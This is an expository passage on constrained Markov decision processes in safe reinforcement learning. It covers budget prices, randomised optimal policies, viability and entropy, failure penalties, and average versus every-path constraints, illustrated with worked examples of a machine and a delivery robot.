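A price of zero means that extra budget would not increase the reward. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) gives a condition for a positive price, which is that the budget lies strictly between the costs of the lowest-cost and highest-cost policies. This condition is sufficient if the highest-cost policy is also the only one with the highest reward, but not in general. Suppose the machine had a fourth setting that used 2 units per step and made nothing, so that the highest-cost policy cost 20. A budget of 12 would meet the condition, but the price would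 still be zero because running fast all the time costs only 10.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, one that takes a fixed action in each state, but an MDP with a budget may not. The machine's only deterministic policies are the three rows of its first table. With a budget of 3, the best of these that stays within the limit is idling, which has a reward of 0. Choosing between actions by a coin toss raises the reward to 3.75. The mix can include an action that would exceed the budget on its own, such as slow running in this example. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) makes the same point for average constraints in general.

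The best policy can also depend on where the agent is likely to start. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, and a discount factor of zero, so only the first step counts. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns 0, or move right, which earns 1. On the right, it can only stay, which also earns 1. The constraint requires the average of a second reward to be at least zero. This reward is the same as the first, except that moving right earns −1.

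If the agent starts on the left 80% of the time, the other 20% of starts earn enough of the second reward to allow moving right on a quarter of the left starts. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, it can move right on two-thirds of them. If it starts there no more than half the time, it can always move right. An ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every starting state, but here no single policy is best for all three cases. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example whose only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal.

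Knowing the right Lagrange multiplier is not enough to find the right policy. At a multiplier of 1.25, running slowly has a net reward of 0.5 − 1.25 × 0.4 = 0, the same as idling, so a program that solves the ordinary MDP may return either action or any mixture of the two. Idling all the time earns nothing, and running slowly all the time exceeds the budget. The policy must also use exactly 3 units, and only the 75% mixture does so.

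*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem with a patrol. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the area between them. From the middle it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem exactly. But no fixed weights on the three places guarantee that an agent will learn this policy. If the weights are all equal, for example, every policy scores the same, including one that never leaves the first region.

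They address this by changing the weights while the agent acts. A region's weight rises when the agent has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent too much. They prove that the agent's path then meets the requirements in the long run and comes close to the best reward, even though the policy keeps changing. In the workshop, a price that rose after overspending and fell after underspending would make the machine alternate between idling and running slowly.

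#### How much randomness is necessary

The number of equations in the linear program limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than equations. Without a budget, there is one flow equation per state. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one action with a positive frequency, so each has exactly one and the policy is deterministic. A budget adds one equation and so allows one more positive frequency, so at most one state needs to randomise between two actions. When demand varies, the machine's optimal policy randomises only when demand is high.

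Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, prove the general bound that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one, even if there are infinitely many states. They also prove that the agent can stop randomising after some step if its policy may depend on time. For a budget of 3, the machine can idle for two steps, run slowly with probability 0.26 on the third, and run slowly from then on. This policy randomises only once, and in expectation it costs 3 and earns 3.75.

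A single random draw at the start could also decide whether the machine runs slowly forever, with probability 0.75, or idles forever. The expected totals are again the same, but the cost of a single run is now either 4 or 0. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) shows that such mixtures are enough in much more general models without discounting. With J constraints on non-negative costs, and under mild conditions, the optimum is a mixture of at most J + 1 deterministic policies. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) lowers this bound by counting only the constraints that bind at the optimum.

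*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes which policies to mix. The best trade-offs between two costs lie on connected straight segments with deterministic policies at the corners, and the policies at neighbouring corners differ in only one state. The agent therefore randomizes only in that state, with a probability that depends on how often each policy visits it. If the first policy visits the state twice as often as the second, an equal mixture of their state-action frequencies requires taking the first policy's action there with probability 2/3.

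Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, give new proofs that deterministic policies are enough when no single state has a positive probability, as happens with continuous noise. The noise can then supply the randomness that a coin toss would otherwise provide. For example, a machine whose temperature varied continuously could run slowly or idle depending on the later decimals of the reading.

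Designers may also want to avoid randomness because it is hard to justify a decision that depended on chance. Szepesvári mentions websites and self-driving cars as examples. But requiring a deterministic policy can make the problem much harder to solve. Even checking whether a deterministic policy exists that satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

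Szepesvári proves this using the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. A deterministic policy is a fixed route, and with N towns it earns exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it returns home every N steps, having visited each town once. Two constraints can fix the total at that value, so finding a deterministic policy that satisfies them is as hard as finding the round trip.

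### Why an optimal policy uses the whole budget

The machine used its whole budget whenever the budget was below 10, the cost of running fast all the time. Fan and colleagues prove the general theorem in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If there are finitely many states and actions, at least one policy meets the limit δ, and every policy that would be optimal without the limit exceeds it, then every optimal policy under the limit has an expected cost of exactly δ.

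Suppose, for contradiction, that a policy π* is optimal under the limit but costs less than δ. Let π₀ be a policy that is optimal without the limit. By assumption, every such policy costs more than δ. π₀ must also earn strictly more than π*, because otherwise π* would be optimal without the limit too and would have to cost more than δ.

Now mix the occupancy measures of the two policies, giving weight w to π₀ and 1 − w to π*. The flow equations are linear, so the mixture satisfies them and belongs to some policy. Its reward and cost are the weighted averages of the originals. The cost stays within the limit as long as

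w ≤ ( δ − J_C(π*) ) / ( J_C(π₀) − J_C(π*) )

The right side is positive, because π* has slack and π₀ costs more than π*. A small positive w therefore gives a policy that meets the limit and earns more than π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* is optimal.

The machine has a budget of 7. Running slowly all the time costs 4 and running fast all the time costs 10, so w, the weight on running fast, can be as high as (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 1/2. The mixture with that weight is the optimal policy.

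The theorem doesn't apply if some policy that is optimal without the limit stays within the budget. For example, with a budget of 12, the machine runs fast and leaves 2 units unused. The proof also requires that the agent can mix policies. If the machine must keep to one speed, the best it can do with a budget of 7 is to run slowly, which leaves 3 units unused.

Machine learning usually represents policies with neural networks, and a given network may not be able to represent every policy. Fan and colleagues show that the result carries over if the network can represent a policy with the best possible reward under the limit. Training may still stop at a worse policy, with or without slack.

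A policy can also use the whole budget without being optimal. The machine that ran fast 30% of the time used all 3 units and earned 3 instead of 3.75. A workshop that used its spare electricity to heat an empty room would reach the limit without making anything more. Fan and colleagues, whose training method steers policies towards the limit, calculate that a small step in that direction raises the reward only if the changes to the policy that increase its cost also tend to increase its reward.

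The theorem concerns only the budget boundary, so it has no bearing on how close an agent comes to dangerous states. Even if the cost counts visits to those states, the theorem fixes only the expected discounted number of visits.

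## Constraints as edges of a safe region: viability and entropy

A limit of zero falls doesn't specify how far the delivery robot should stay from the stairs. A route through the middle of the hall and a route along the top step can both meet the limit, and under that limit alone the robot should take whichever earns more reward. Some robotics researchers argue that it should prefer the middle of the hall. More of its actions are safe there, so a slip or a badly chosen action is less likely to end in a fall.

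### How forbidden states remove actions further back

This position uses terms from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed and, with Bayen and Saint-Pierre, set out in *Viability Theory*. The failure set consists of the states the agent must never enter. The viability kernel consists of the states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and a viable action keeps the agent inside it.

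*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a spaceship that hovers at one of four heights, with stronger gravity lower down. At each height it can let itself fall or fire its thrusters at one of two strengths. At the lowest height it will crash whatever it does. One height up, only one of the three actions prevents a crash, and the ship can never climb back up.

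Now put the delivery robot on a grid of twelve cells. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A ramp runs down the middle column to a stairwell, and on the ramp the robot rolls one cell down whatever it does. The table gives the number of viable actions in each cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 0 (upper ramp) | 3 |
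| Row 3 | 3 | 0 (lower ramp) | 3 |
| Row 4 | 3 | stairwell | 3 |

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) computes such numbers by removing actions in repeated passes. The first pass removes every action that enters the stairwell directly: one from each cell beside it and all four from the lower ramp. The lower ramp then has no actions left, so the second pass removes every move onto it, including all four from the upper ramp. The third pass removes the moves onto the upper ramp. A fourth pass removes nothing, and the nine cells that still have actions are the viability kernel. The middle cell of row 1 has lost an action although it is three cells from the stairwell.

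### Counting viable actions

Heim and Spröwitz used viable actions to compare two designs for a running robot's leg before anyone had written a controller for either. One leg was a straight spring and the other had a sprung knee. The state was the robot's height at the top of each hop, and the action was the angle at which the leg landed. Both legs had the same viability kernel, so comparing their safe states would have shown no difference. But the leg with the knee had 36% more viable combinations of state and action.

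They then asked which actions would remain safe if noise shifted the landing angle. For the straight leg, no safe action was left once the noise exceeded 10.75 degrees either way. The leg with the knee could tolerate 20 degrees. They also tuned the springs of a simulated one-legged robot to increase the share of viable combinations, which rose from 8% to 23%, while the viability kernel hardly changed. These comparisons cover errors in the action, not in the model of the robot.

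Heim and colleagues used the number of viable actions in a state to measure its safety, and showed how a program can learn this measure by trying actions, without a model of the dynamics. They suggest keeping the agent in states with more than some minimum number of viable actions, and argue that it can stay in such states indefinitely. This does not follow if the minimum is above zero, because a state may have three viable actions that all lead to states with only one. A designer who needs the guarantee can treat states with too few viable actions as failures and trim again.

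Massiani and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on viability and entropy, reject a measure that adds up the logarithms of these counts along the agent's path, because it has a similar weakness. Suppose the robot has three viable actions in a lobby, all of which leave it in the lobby. On a landing it also has three, but only one keeps it there, and each of the other two shuts it in a cupboard where it can only wait. A robot that stays on the landing has three viable actions at every step, so it scores as well as a robot in the lobby, even though a single random action would probably shut it in a cupboard permanently.

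They instead measure the entropy of the agent's own choices, which counts an action only to the extent that the agent might take it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that chooses at random in the lobby collects a total entropy of 10 × ln 3, or 11.0. On the landing the best possible total is only 2.3, because the robot can't choose at random without risking the cupboard.

### Why a reward for entropy creates distance

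The agent in the 2025 paper maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(A | sₜ) ) ]

over the policies that are certain to avoid failure. Here α is the temperature, the weight of entropy relative to reward. This is the maximum occupancy principle with β = 0, plus a task reward and a safety constraint.

A safe policy never takes an unviable action. In a state s with n(s) viable actions, its entropy is therefore at most that of an even choice among them:

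H(A | s) ≤ ln n(s)

An agent that always has four viable actions and chooses freely among them earns α ln 4 per step from entropy. With three it earns α ln 3. If γ = 0.9, the difference over an unlimited future is

α · (ln 4 − ln 3) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 2.9α

At a temperature of 1, it would therefore be worth giving up as much as 2.9 units of reward to move from a place with three viable actions to one with four and stay there. At a temperature of 0.1, it would be worth giving up only 0.29. Spending three steps at the edge, with three viable actions instead of four, lowers the limit on total entropy by only 0.78α, so a quick pass beside the stairs can still be worthwhile.

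The effect also reaches states that have the same number of viable actions as their neighbours. Suppose the robot on the twelve-cell grid has no task, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. Under the safe policy with the most entropy, the top corners have a value of 12.5 and the cell between them has a value of 12.2. The three cells down each side have values of 12.0, 11.6 and 11.5. In row 3, the robot moves up with probability 0.42, stays put with probability 0.31 and moves down with probability 0.27. All three actions lead to cells with three viable actions, but the upper cell is nearer to the corner, which has four.

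Massiani and colleagues prove that total entropy never falls as the temperature rises. Let policy A be optimal at temperature α and policy B at a higher temperature β, and write G for expected reward and S for expected total entropy. Each policy is the best at its own temperature, so

G_A + α · S_A ≥ G_B + α · S_B

G_B + β · S_B ≥ G_A + β · S_A

Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives (β − α)(S_B − S_A) ≥ 0, so B has at least as much entropy as A. The first inequality then implies that B earns no more reward than A.

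Their first theorem describes the limit as α grows. Dividing the objective by α gives G/α + S, and because rewards are bounded, the first term vanishes. The optimal policy therefore approaches the safe policy with the greatest total entropy, which does not depend on the task.

### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Designers rarely know in advance which actions are viable, so agents usually have to learn from failures. Designers commonly subtract a penalty p from the reward when the agent enters the failure set, then train the agent as if there were no constraint.

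*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows when a penalty for failure is enough to keep an agent with no entropy term safe. The paper considers deterministic systems in which an agent that leaves the viability kernel fails within some maximum time. It proves that, for any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe and achieves the same return as the best safe policy. Raising the penalty further does no harm, because a safe agent never incurs it.

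The penalty threshold depends on how much reward the agent can collect before it fails and how long failure takes. The penalty must be large enough to make leaving the kernel worth less than staying, even in the kernel's worst state. If failure comes T steps after the agent leaves, the penalty is discounted by a factor of γᵀ, so the threshold can grow exponentially with T.

Their example is a robot on a shelf. A badly designed reward gives it −1 per second until it reaches the far end, but +1 per second while it falls off the near end. Suppose driving across takes five seconds and rewards are discounted by a factor of 1/e (about 0.37) per second. For a robot at the near edge to do better by driving across than by falling, the penalty must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one second, 13.7 if it lasts two and 39.0 if it lasts three.

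A better reward can make the penalty almost unnecessary. In a simulation, a satellite had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. In one version, it received a reward of 1 whenever it was near the right height, regardless of its speed. It could collect this reward even when it could no longer avoid failure, and safety required a penalty of 111. When the satellite received the reward only at the right height with no vertical speed, any positive penalty was enough.

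These results apply only when the limit is zero failures. With a positive budget, even the right price may leave the agent indifferent between safe and costly actions, as it did for the workshop's machine. With a limit of zero, the problem is an ordinary MDP restricted to the kernel's states and the viable actions. The agent doesn't need to randomize, and the proof of the boundary theorem doesn't apply because there is no slack to use up. If random disturbances could cause failure from every state, the kernel would be empty. According to the 2021 paper, penalties would then probably make the policy worse at its task.

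Adding entropy to the objective weakens the result. Like the occupancy agent, the optimal agent then gives every action a positive probability, proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, so no finite penalty makes the whole policy safe.

The second theorem in Massiani and colleagues' 2025 paper shows how close a penalty can come. For any positive temperature and any two tolerances δ and ε, a large enough penalty has two effects:

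- In every state of the kernel, the policy takes each unviable action with probability at most δ.
- The probability of each viable action differs by less than ε from its probability under the best safe policy.

For small enough δ, the most probable action in each state of the kernel is viable. An agent that always takes this action, called the mode, is therefore perfectly safe with a finite penalty. Unless actions tie, it also takes the same actions as the mode of the best safe policy.

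### Why a higher temperature needs a higher penalty

The penalty that the proof uses grows in a straight line with the temperature, and a single choice shows why. Suppose the robot has three safe actions and one that causes an immediate fall, and that all four are equally good apart from the penalty. The probability of a fall is then 1/(1 + 3 · exp(p/α)). With a penalty of 10, it rises quickly with temperature:

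| Temperature | Probability of a fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% |
| 5 | 4.3% |
| 10 | 10.9% |
| 50 | 21.4% |

Only the ratio of penalty to temperature matters here, so a designer who doubles the temperature must double the penalty to keep the risk the same. If the penalty stays fixed as the temperature rises, the robot approaches an even choice among the four actions, and its chance of falling approaches one in four. Raising the temperature moves the robot away from the edge only while the penalty is large enough to act as a constraint.

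The value of failing also depends on what happens afterwards. In the version of the cliff grid where agents can fall, an agent that falls stays in the cliff forever but can still choose among four actions, all with the same effect. It also stops losing reward at each step. Apart from the penalty for falling, failure is therefore worth as much as reaching the target. If the episode instead ends at failure, the agent also loses all its later entropy, which acts as an extra penalty that automatically grows with the temperature.

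### The cliff, the pendulum and the hopper

Massiani and colleagues first tested these ideas on a grid small enough to solve numerically. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, the target is the right column, and three cells in the middle of the bottom row are the cliff. Each step outside the target and the cliff costs 1. In the fenced version, moves into the cliff are unavailable, so cells beside it have three actions and all other cells have four.

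As the temperature rose, the most probable path moved away from the cliff. When entropy was the only reward, agents that started on the right headed for the target, where all four actions stay available forever, while those that started on the left headed for the top left corner. Without the fence, a large enough penalty produced the same behaviour as the fence had, but raising the temperature at a fixed penalty made the policy less safe, as the theory predicts.

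The other two tests used soft actor-critic, a standard method that trains neural networks to maximise reward plus entropy. The researchers ran training 25 times at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, without added disturbance. They then had each agent take its most probable action at every step, added random noise to that action, and recorded how often the agent avoided failure in 100 episodes.

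In the first of these tests, a pendulum starts upright. Tipping beyond 90 degrees counts as failure and carries a penalty of 90. The reward is highest at 40 degrees, but the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum there, so the agent does best by leaning as far as it can while still being able to recover. Agents trained at higher temperatures leaned less and received less reward.

The second test used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. The penalty for falling was 500, although a table of settings in the paper gives 300. The average rates of avoiding failure in the two tests include:

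| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 2.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% | 34% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The noise is large relative to the controls, which range from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for the hopper. In the pendulum, a higher temperature clearly helps up to 0.9. The hopper's results varied widely between runs with the same settings, and without noise it failed more often at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.5.

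The hopper also moved forward more slowly at the higher temperatures that made it more robust, and in some runs it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. A hopper that stands still counts as a success in the table, so part of the improvement comes from agents that were not doing the task. In both tests, a failure ended the episode, so the effective penalty grew with the temperature. The tests are therefore weak evidence on whether a fixed penalty would be enough in a system that keeps running after a failure.

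### What the theorems leave open

The paper proves the limit on entropy, the effect of temperature on total entropy and the approximation by penalties. In the experiments, the most probable path stays away from the edge and withstands noise, but no theorem in the paper gives a distance from the edge or an amount of noise the agent can survive. The paper defines a policy as more robust if it has more total entropy, so its theorem about robustness is about entropy.

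The theorem about temperature concerns the random policy, but the tests used an agent that always takes the most probable action. Unless actions tie for most probable, that agent has no entropy, so it is among the least robust by the paper's own measure. The argument that it is robust is indirect. The random policy avoids places where few actions are viable, so its most probable path should avoid them too, and noise along that path should then be less likely to cause a failure.

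Massiani and colleagues conjecture that entropy acts as a soft margin, keeping the agent a certain distance from the edge with a certain probability. Entropy alone does not always produce such a margin, since the occupancy agent that balanced a pole sometimes moved its cart close to the end of the track. Barrier methods instead let a designer set the margin directly.

### When entropy leads towards failure

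The case for staying in states where many actions are viable is weakest when the task requires precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. Any negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and earns 1 if its number is between −0.1 and 0.1, but loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it picks.

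An agent that maximises only reward goes to the good state and picks 0. At a temperature of 1, the entropy bonus for choosing uniformly over an interval is the logarithm of its length. With this bonus, the good state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.6, and the bad state about −1 + ln 2 = −0.3. Soft actor-critic learned to go to the bad state, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Zhang and colleagues used to represent methods without an entropy objective, learned to go to the good one.

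This is consistent with the theorem about penalties. If the loss in the bad state were 2 instead of 1, that state would be worth about −1.3 and the agent would prefer the good one. The example shows what happens when the penalty is too small for the temperature. The mistake is easy to make because the only successful route passes through a state with few acceptable actions, while the actions in a doomed state are all equally bad, which can make that state look attractive.

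Zhang and colleagues prove that adding intermediate states to any MDP with continuous actions can make the entropy-maximising agent follow any chosen policy, including the worst one, without changing the reward-maximising policy.

They found similar behaviour in simulations of a fast wheeled vehicle and a four-rotor drone. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, soft actor-critic steered it further off, while PPO braked and steered it back. A modified soft actor-critic, which ignored entropy wherever it changed the ranking of actions too much, mostly corrected these errors. On three other tasks, including the standard hopper, ordinary soft actor-critic did better than PPO.

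The pendulum is close to the ideal case for entropy because its upright position is far from failure and many actions are safe there. A quadrotor that must make precise corrections throughout its flight has no such position unless it leaves its path.

Entropy also protects against some disturbances better than others. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that entropy can preserve an agent's reward when rewards or dynamics change, which is different from avoiding failure. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that this protection has limits. No bonus that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can equal the loss from the worst change in the dynamics. For example, if every state gives the same reward, changing the dynamics never reduces the agent's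 reward, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy.

Ashlag and colleagues also trained agents to cross an empty grid and then added obstacles. Agents trained with action entropy coped well with small obstacles scattered over the grid. They did much worse when a large wall blocked part of it, because their random actions stayed close to a single route. Agents that were also rewarded for visiting a wide range of states found a way round the wall more often. An agent can therefore have several viable actions at every step and still depend on one route staying open.

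## Whether a constraint must hold on average or on every path

The theorem that an optimal policy uses its whole budget applies to limits on average cost. If the limit must hold on every path, the best policy may leave part of the budget unspent on average, which looks wasteful to someone assuming an average limit. Much of the disagreement about whether to use the whole budget or leave a margin comes from this difference.

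Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 1 unit of charge for extra errands. In the morning, it can use 1 unit on an ordinary errand that earns a reward of 1. In the afternoon, an urgent errand comes up with probability 1/2. It also takes 1 unit but earns 3.

If that unit is all the battery has left, the robot can do only one errand. It should hold back in the morning, because holding back earns 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, while going out earns 1.

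If the limit is an average over many days, the robot can do every urgent errand, which uses 0.5 units a day and earns 1.5. The other 0.5 units cover the morning errand on half of the days, which adds 0.5, for a total of 2.0 a day. But the robot has to decide about the morning errand before it knows whether there will be an urgent one in the afternoon, so on one day in four it does both and uses 2 units.

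A chance constraint, which caps the probability of overspending, gives a result in between:

| Limit | Days with a morning errand | Expected reward | Average spending | Chance of spending 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than 1 | None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| More than 1 on at most 10% of days | 20% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 10% |
| At most 1 on average | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

In the top row, the robot spends only half its budget on average, yet no policy that keeps to the limit every day earns more. Applying the proof of the boundary theorem here would mean mixing in some morning errands until average spending reached 1, but that mixture breaks the limit on some days. The robot uses its last unit on half of all days, so the unspent budget isn't a safety margin.

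### What unspent budget is worth

When the limit must hold every day, what the robot can do in the afternoon depends on what it spent in the morning. The state therefore has to include the remaining budget. Let V(b) be the value of having b units at midday, before the robot knows whether an urgent errand will come. Then V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the value in the morning is

max{ 1 + V(0), 0 + V(1) } = max{ 1, 1.5 } = 1.5

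If unspent charge expired at midday, the unit would be worth only 1. Being able to carry it over adds 0.5, which is the option value of unspent budget. As before, the Bellman equation already includes this value.

None of this 0.5 comes from learning, because the robot loses nothing by reserving the unit for an urgent errand that may not arise. Learning would matter if the robot could also do the ordinary errand in the afternoon. The unit would then be worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 at midday, compared with 1.5 if the robot had to choose its afternoon errand in advance. The difference of 0.5 is quasi-option value.

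*Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) shows the same effect in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses between actions and has to learn their average rewards by trying them. Total cost after t rounds may never exceed ct, where c is a fixed allowance per round. A simple approach takes a method designed for a single final budget and makes it skip any round that would break this limit. That method doesn't reserve budget for high-cost actions, so it can stay close to the limit and have to skip many rounds. In simulations, it could lose more reward this way than a method that accounted for the running limit when choosing actions.

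An average limit lets a planner do something a battery can't, which is to move budget between futures that can't both happen. With an average budget of only 0.5, the robot can still do every urgent errand by allotting 1 unit to afternoons with an urgent errand and nothing to the others. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, builds a general method on this idea. An agent with budget b chooses an action and a budget b(s′) for each possible next state s′, subject to

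c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b

Under an every-path limit, each b(s′) may be at most b − c(s, a), so an unlucky branch can't borrow from a lucky one.

Brahmanage and Kumar use a fixed rule for dividing the budget when transitions are random. Each next state receives the least expected cost still possible from there, plus an equal share of what is left over. The average budget stays correct, and states with unavoidable costs get more. But the division does not depend on where spending would earn the most. In the errand example, both afternoons have a least possible cost of zero, so they receive the same budget. A robot that kept to these budgets would earn 1.5, even though the average limit allows 2.0.

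### Haviv's example

An average limit can also make the best plan look wrong once it is under way. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* gives an example, retold here with the robot. With probability one half, the robot goes permanently to building 1, where it earns nothing and blocks a corridor 20% of the time. Otherwise it chooses between building 2 and building 3 and stays there permanently. In building 2 it earns 10 per step and blocks a corridor at most 5% of the time. In building 3 it earns 20 per step and blocks a corridor 10% of the time. The expected share of time spent blocking corridors must not exceed 12.5%.

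If the robot plans to choose building 3, the expected share is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, which is over the limit, so it has to plan to choose building 2. But a robot that started at the choice between buildings 2 and 3 would pick building 3, since 10% is within the limit and the pay is double. The only optimal policy from the start is therefore not optimal at a state the robot can reach, which violates Bellman's principle.

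Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that arriving at the choice is a different problem from starting there, because the chance of going to building 1 has already used up part of the allowance. Blocking in building 1 exceeds the limit by 7.5 percentage points. The two branches are equally likely, so the limit at the choice falls by the same amount, to 5%, and only building 2 meets it. In general,

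limit at y = original limit − (average excess in the other branches) × P(not y) / P(y)

They prove that an optimal policy remains optimal at later states when each state has its adjusted limit. Their theorem doesn't apply to Haviv's example, because it requires the long-run reward, minus the penalty for blocking, to be the same in every building where the robot may end up. The same conclusion still follows directly. If another choice met the 5% limit and earned more, substituting it into the original plan would earn more within the 12.5% limit, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

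Chong and colleagues admit that the adjusted limit can be unreasonable. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time in expectation. She will almost certainly not win the lottery, and without a win she is broke 20% of the time if she lives carefully. If her chance of winning is 1%, her adjusted limit after a win is 30% + 10% × 99 = 1,020%. She cannot exceed that limit, so the optimal policy is to squander the money. The limit is this high only because winning was so unlikely, which should no longer matter once she has won.

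To fix this, Haviv requires the long-run frequency to stay within the limit on every path. A policy then meets the limit from the start exactly when it meets it from every state the policy can reach, and the lottery winner can no longer squander her money. But no policy meets this requirement in Haviv's example, because the robot might go to building 1, where no action can keep the frequency within the limit.

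Chong and colleagues would apply the limit only to the consequences of decisions, which here means buildings 2 and 3. The robot then chooses building 3 whether it starts at the choice or arrives there later. This makes the plan consistent, but expected blocking is again 15%. The change makes sense if the limit was meant to govern the robot's conduct, but it does not help an owner who promised the tenants that corridors would be blocked at most 12.5% of the time on average across many robots.

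The conflict doesn't arise in every problem. If the robot tosses a coin each morning between a round that uses 6 units and one that uses 14, its long-run average approaches 10 on practically every path. If it tosses once and always keeps to the result, the expected average is still 10, but every path averages 6 or 14. The permanent postings in Haviv's example work like the single toss. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, compare the two requirements and find them equivalent for some classes of problem and different for many others. They show that when the agent can get from any state to any other, a policy depending only on the current state can come as close as desired to the best reward under the every-path limit, provided that some policy meets that limit.

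### Limits that allow some averaging

Some formulations let a planner average over random outcomes within each scenario or starting budget, but not across them. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* caps the probability of a violation at 5% within each scenario, so easy missions can't make up for hard ones. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* sets a separate cap on the probability of overspending for each starting budget.

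Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, go further and limit the expected discounted future cost after every history that can occur. The limit depends only on the current state, which answers Haviv's complaint about limits that change with what might have happened on other paths.

In their example, a process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal chance, and both lead to state 3. There the agent can do nothing or take an action that earns 1 and costs 1. Expected future cost must be zero from state 1 and may be up to 1 from states 2 and 3. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the action, because it would then also do so after state 1. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take the action after state 2, for an expected reward of γ/2.

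This requirement limits future costs but not the total. The robot that does the morning errand on half of the days meets it with a limit of 1 at every stage, because its expected remaining spending is 1 at the start of the day and at most 1 in the afternoon, whatever it spent in the morning. The robot still uses 2 units on one day in four, so this requirement suits a service standard or a continuing risk better than a battery.

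### What is hard to compute

Linear programming efficiently finds the best randomised policy when limits apply on average. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem is harder under their anytime limit, which must hold at every moment. A policy that ignores past costs can be arbitrarily bad, even with one state, two actions and two steps, because it must either be too cautious or risk breaking the limit. The policy therefore has to depend on the cumulative cost, but it doesn't have to randomise. If a randomised policy never breaks the limit, neither does any action it might take, so the agent can take the best of those actions.

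Finding the best policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu prove this using the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. A robot choosing which errands to do from a known series, each with its own reward and battery use, faces the same problem even if nothing is random. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that meets them all can be NP-hard.

The problem is difficult because the agent may have to keep track of many different totals. Fifteen errands with arbitrary costs can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals, but if each cost is a whole number from 0 to 10, there are at most 151. McMahan and Zhu's exact method is therefore fast when the costs can be written with few digits. It took about a minute on random 15-step problems with costs of arbitrary precision.

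For other problems, they round each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps and ε is the amount by which a designer will let the policy exceed the budget. The rounding errors add up to at most ε, so the policy exceeds the budget by no more than ε and earns at least as much as the best policy that stays within it. The method takes polynomial time if the number of limits is fixed and the largest single cost isn't vastly larger than the budget. They prove that some bound on the costs is necessary. Random problems with 100 steps took about two seconds when the policy could exceed the budget by 10%.

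A designer who can't accept any overspending can give the method a budget of B − ε. The method then guarantees only the best reward possible with the smaller budget, which can be much lower than the best reward for B under an every-path limit. If the robot's budget in the errand example drops from 1 to 0.99, its expected reward drops from 1.5 to zero, whereas under an average limit it drops from 2.0 to 1.99. In McMahan and Zhu's random tests, however, the strict version earned nearly as much reward as the version that could overspend.

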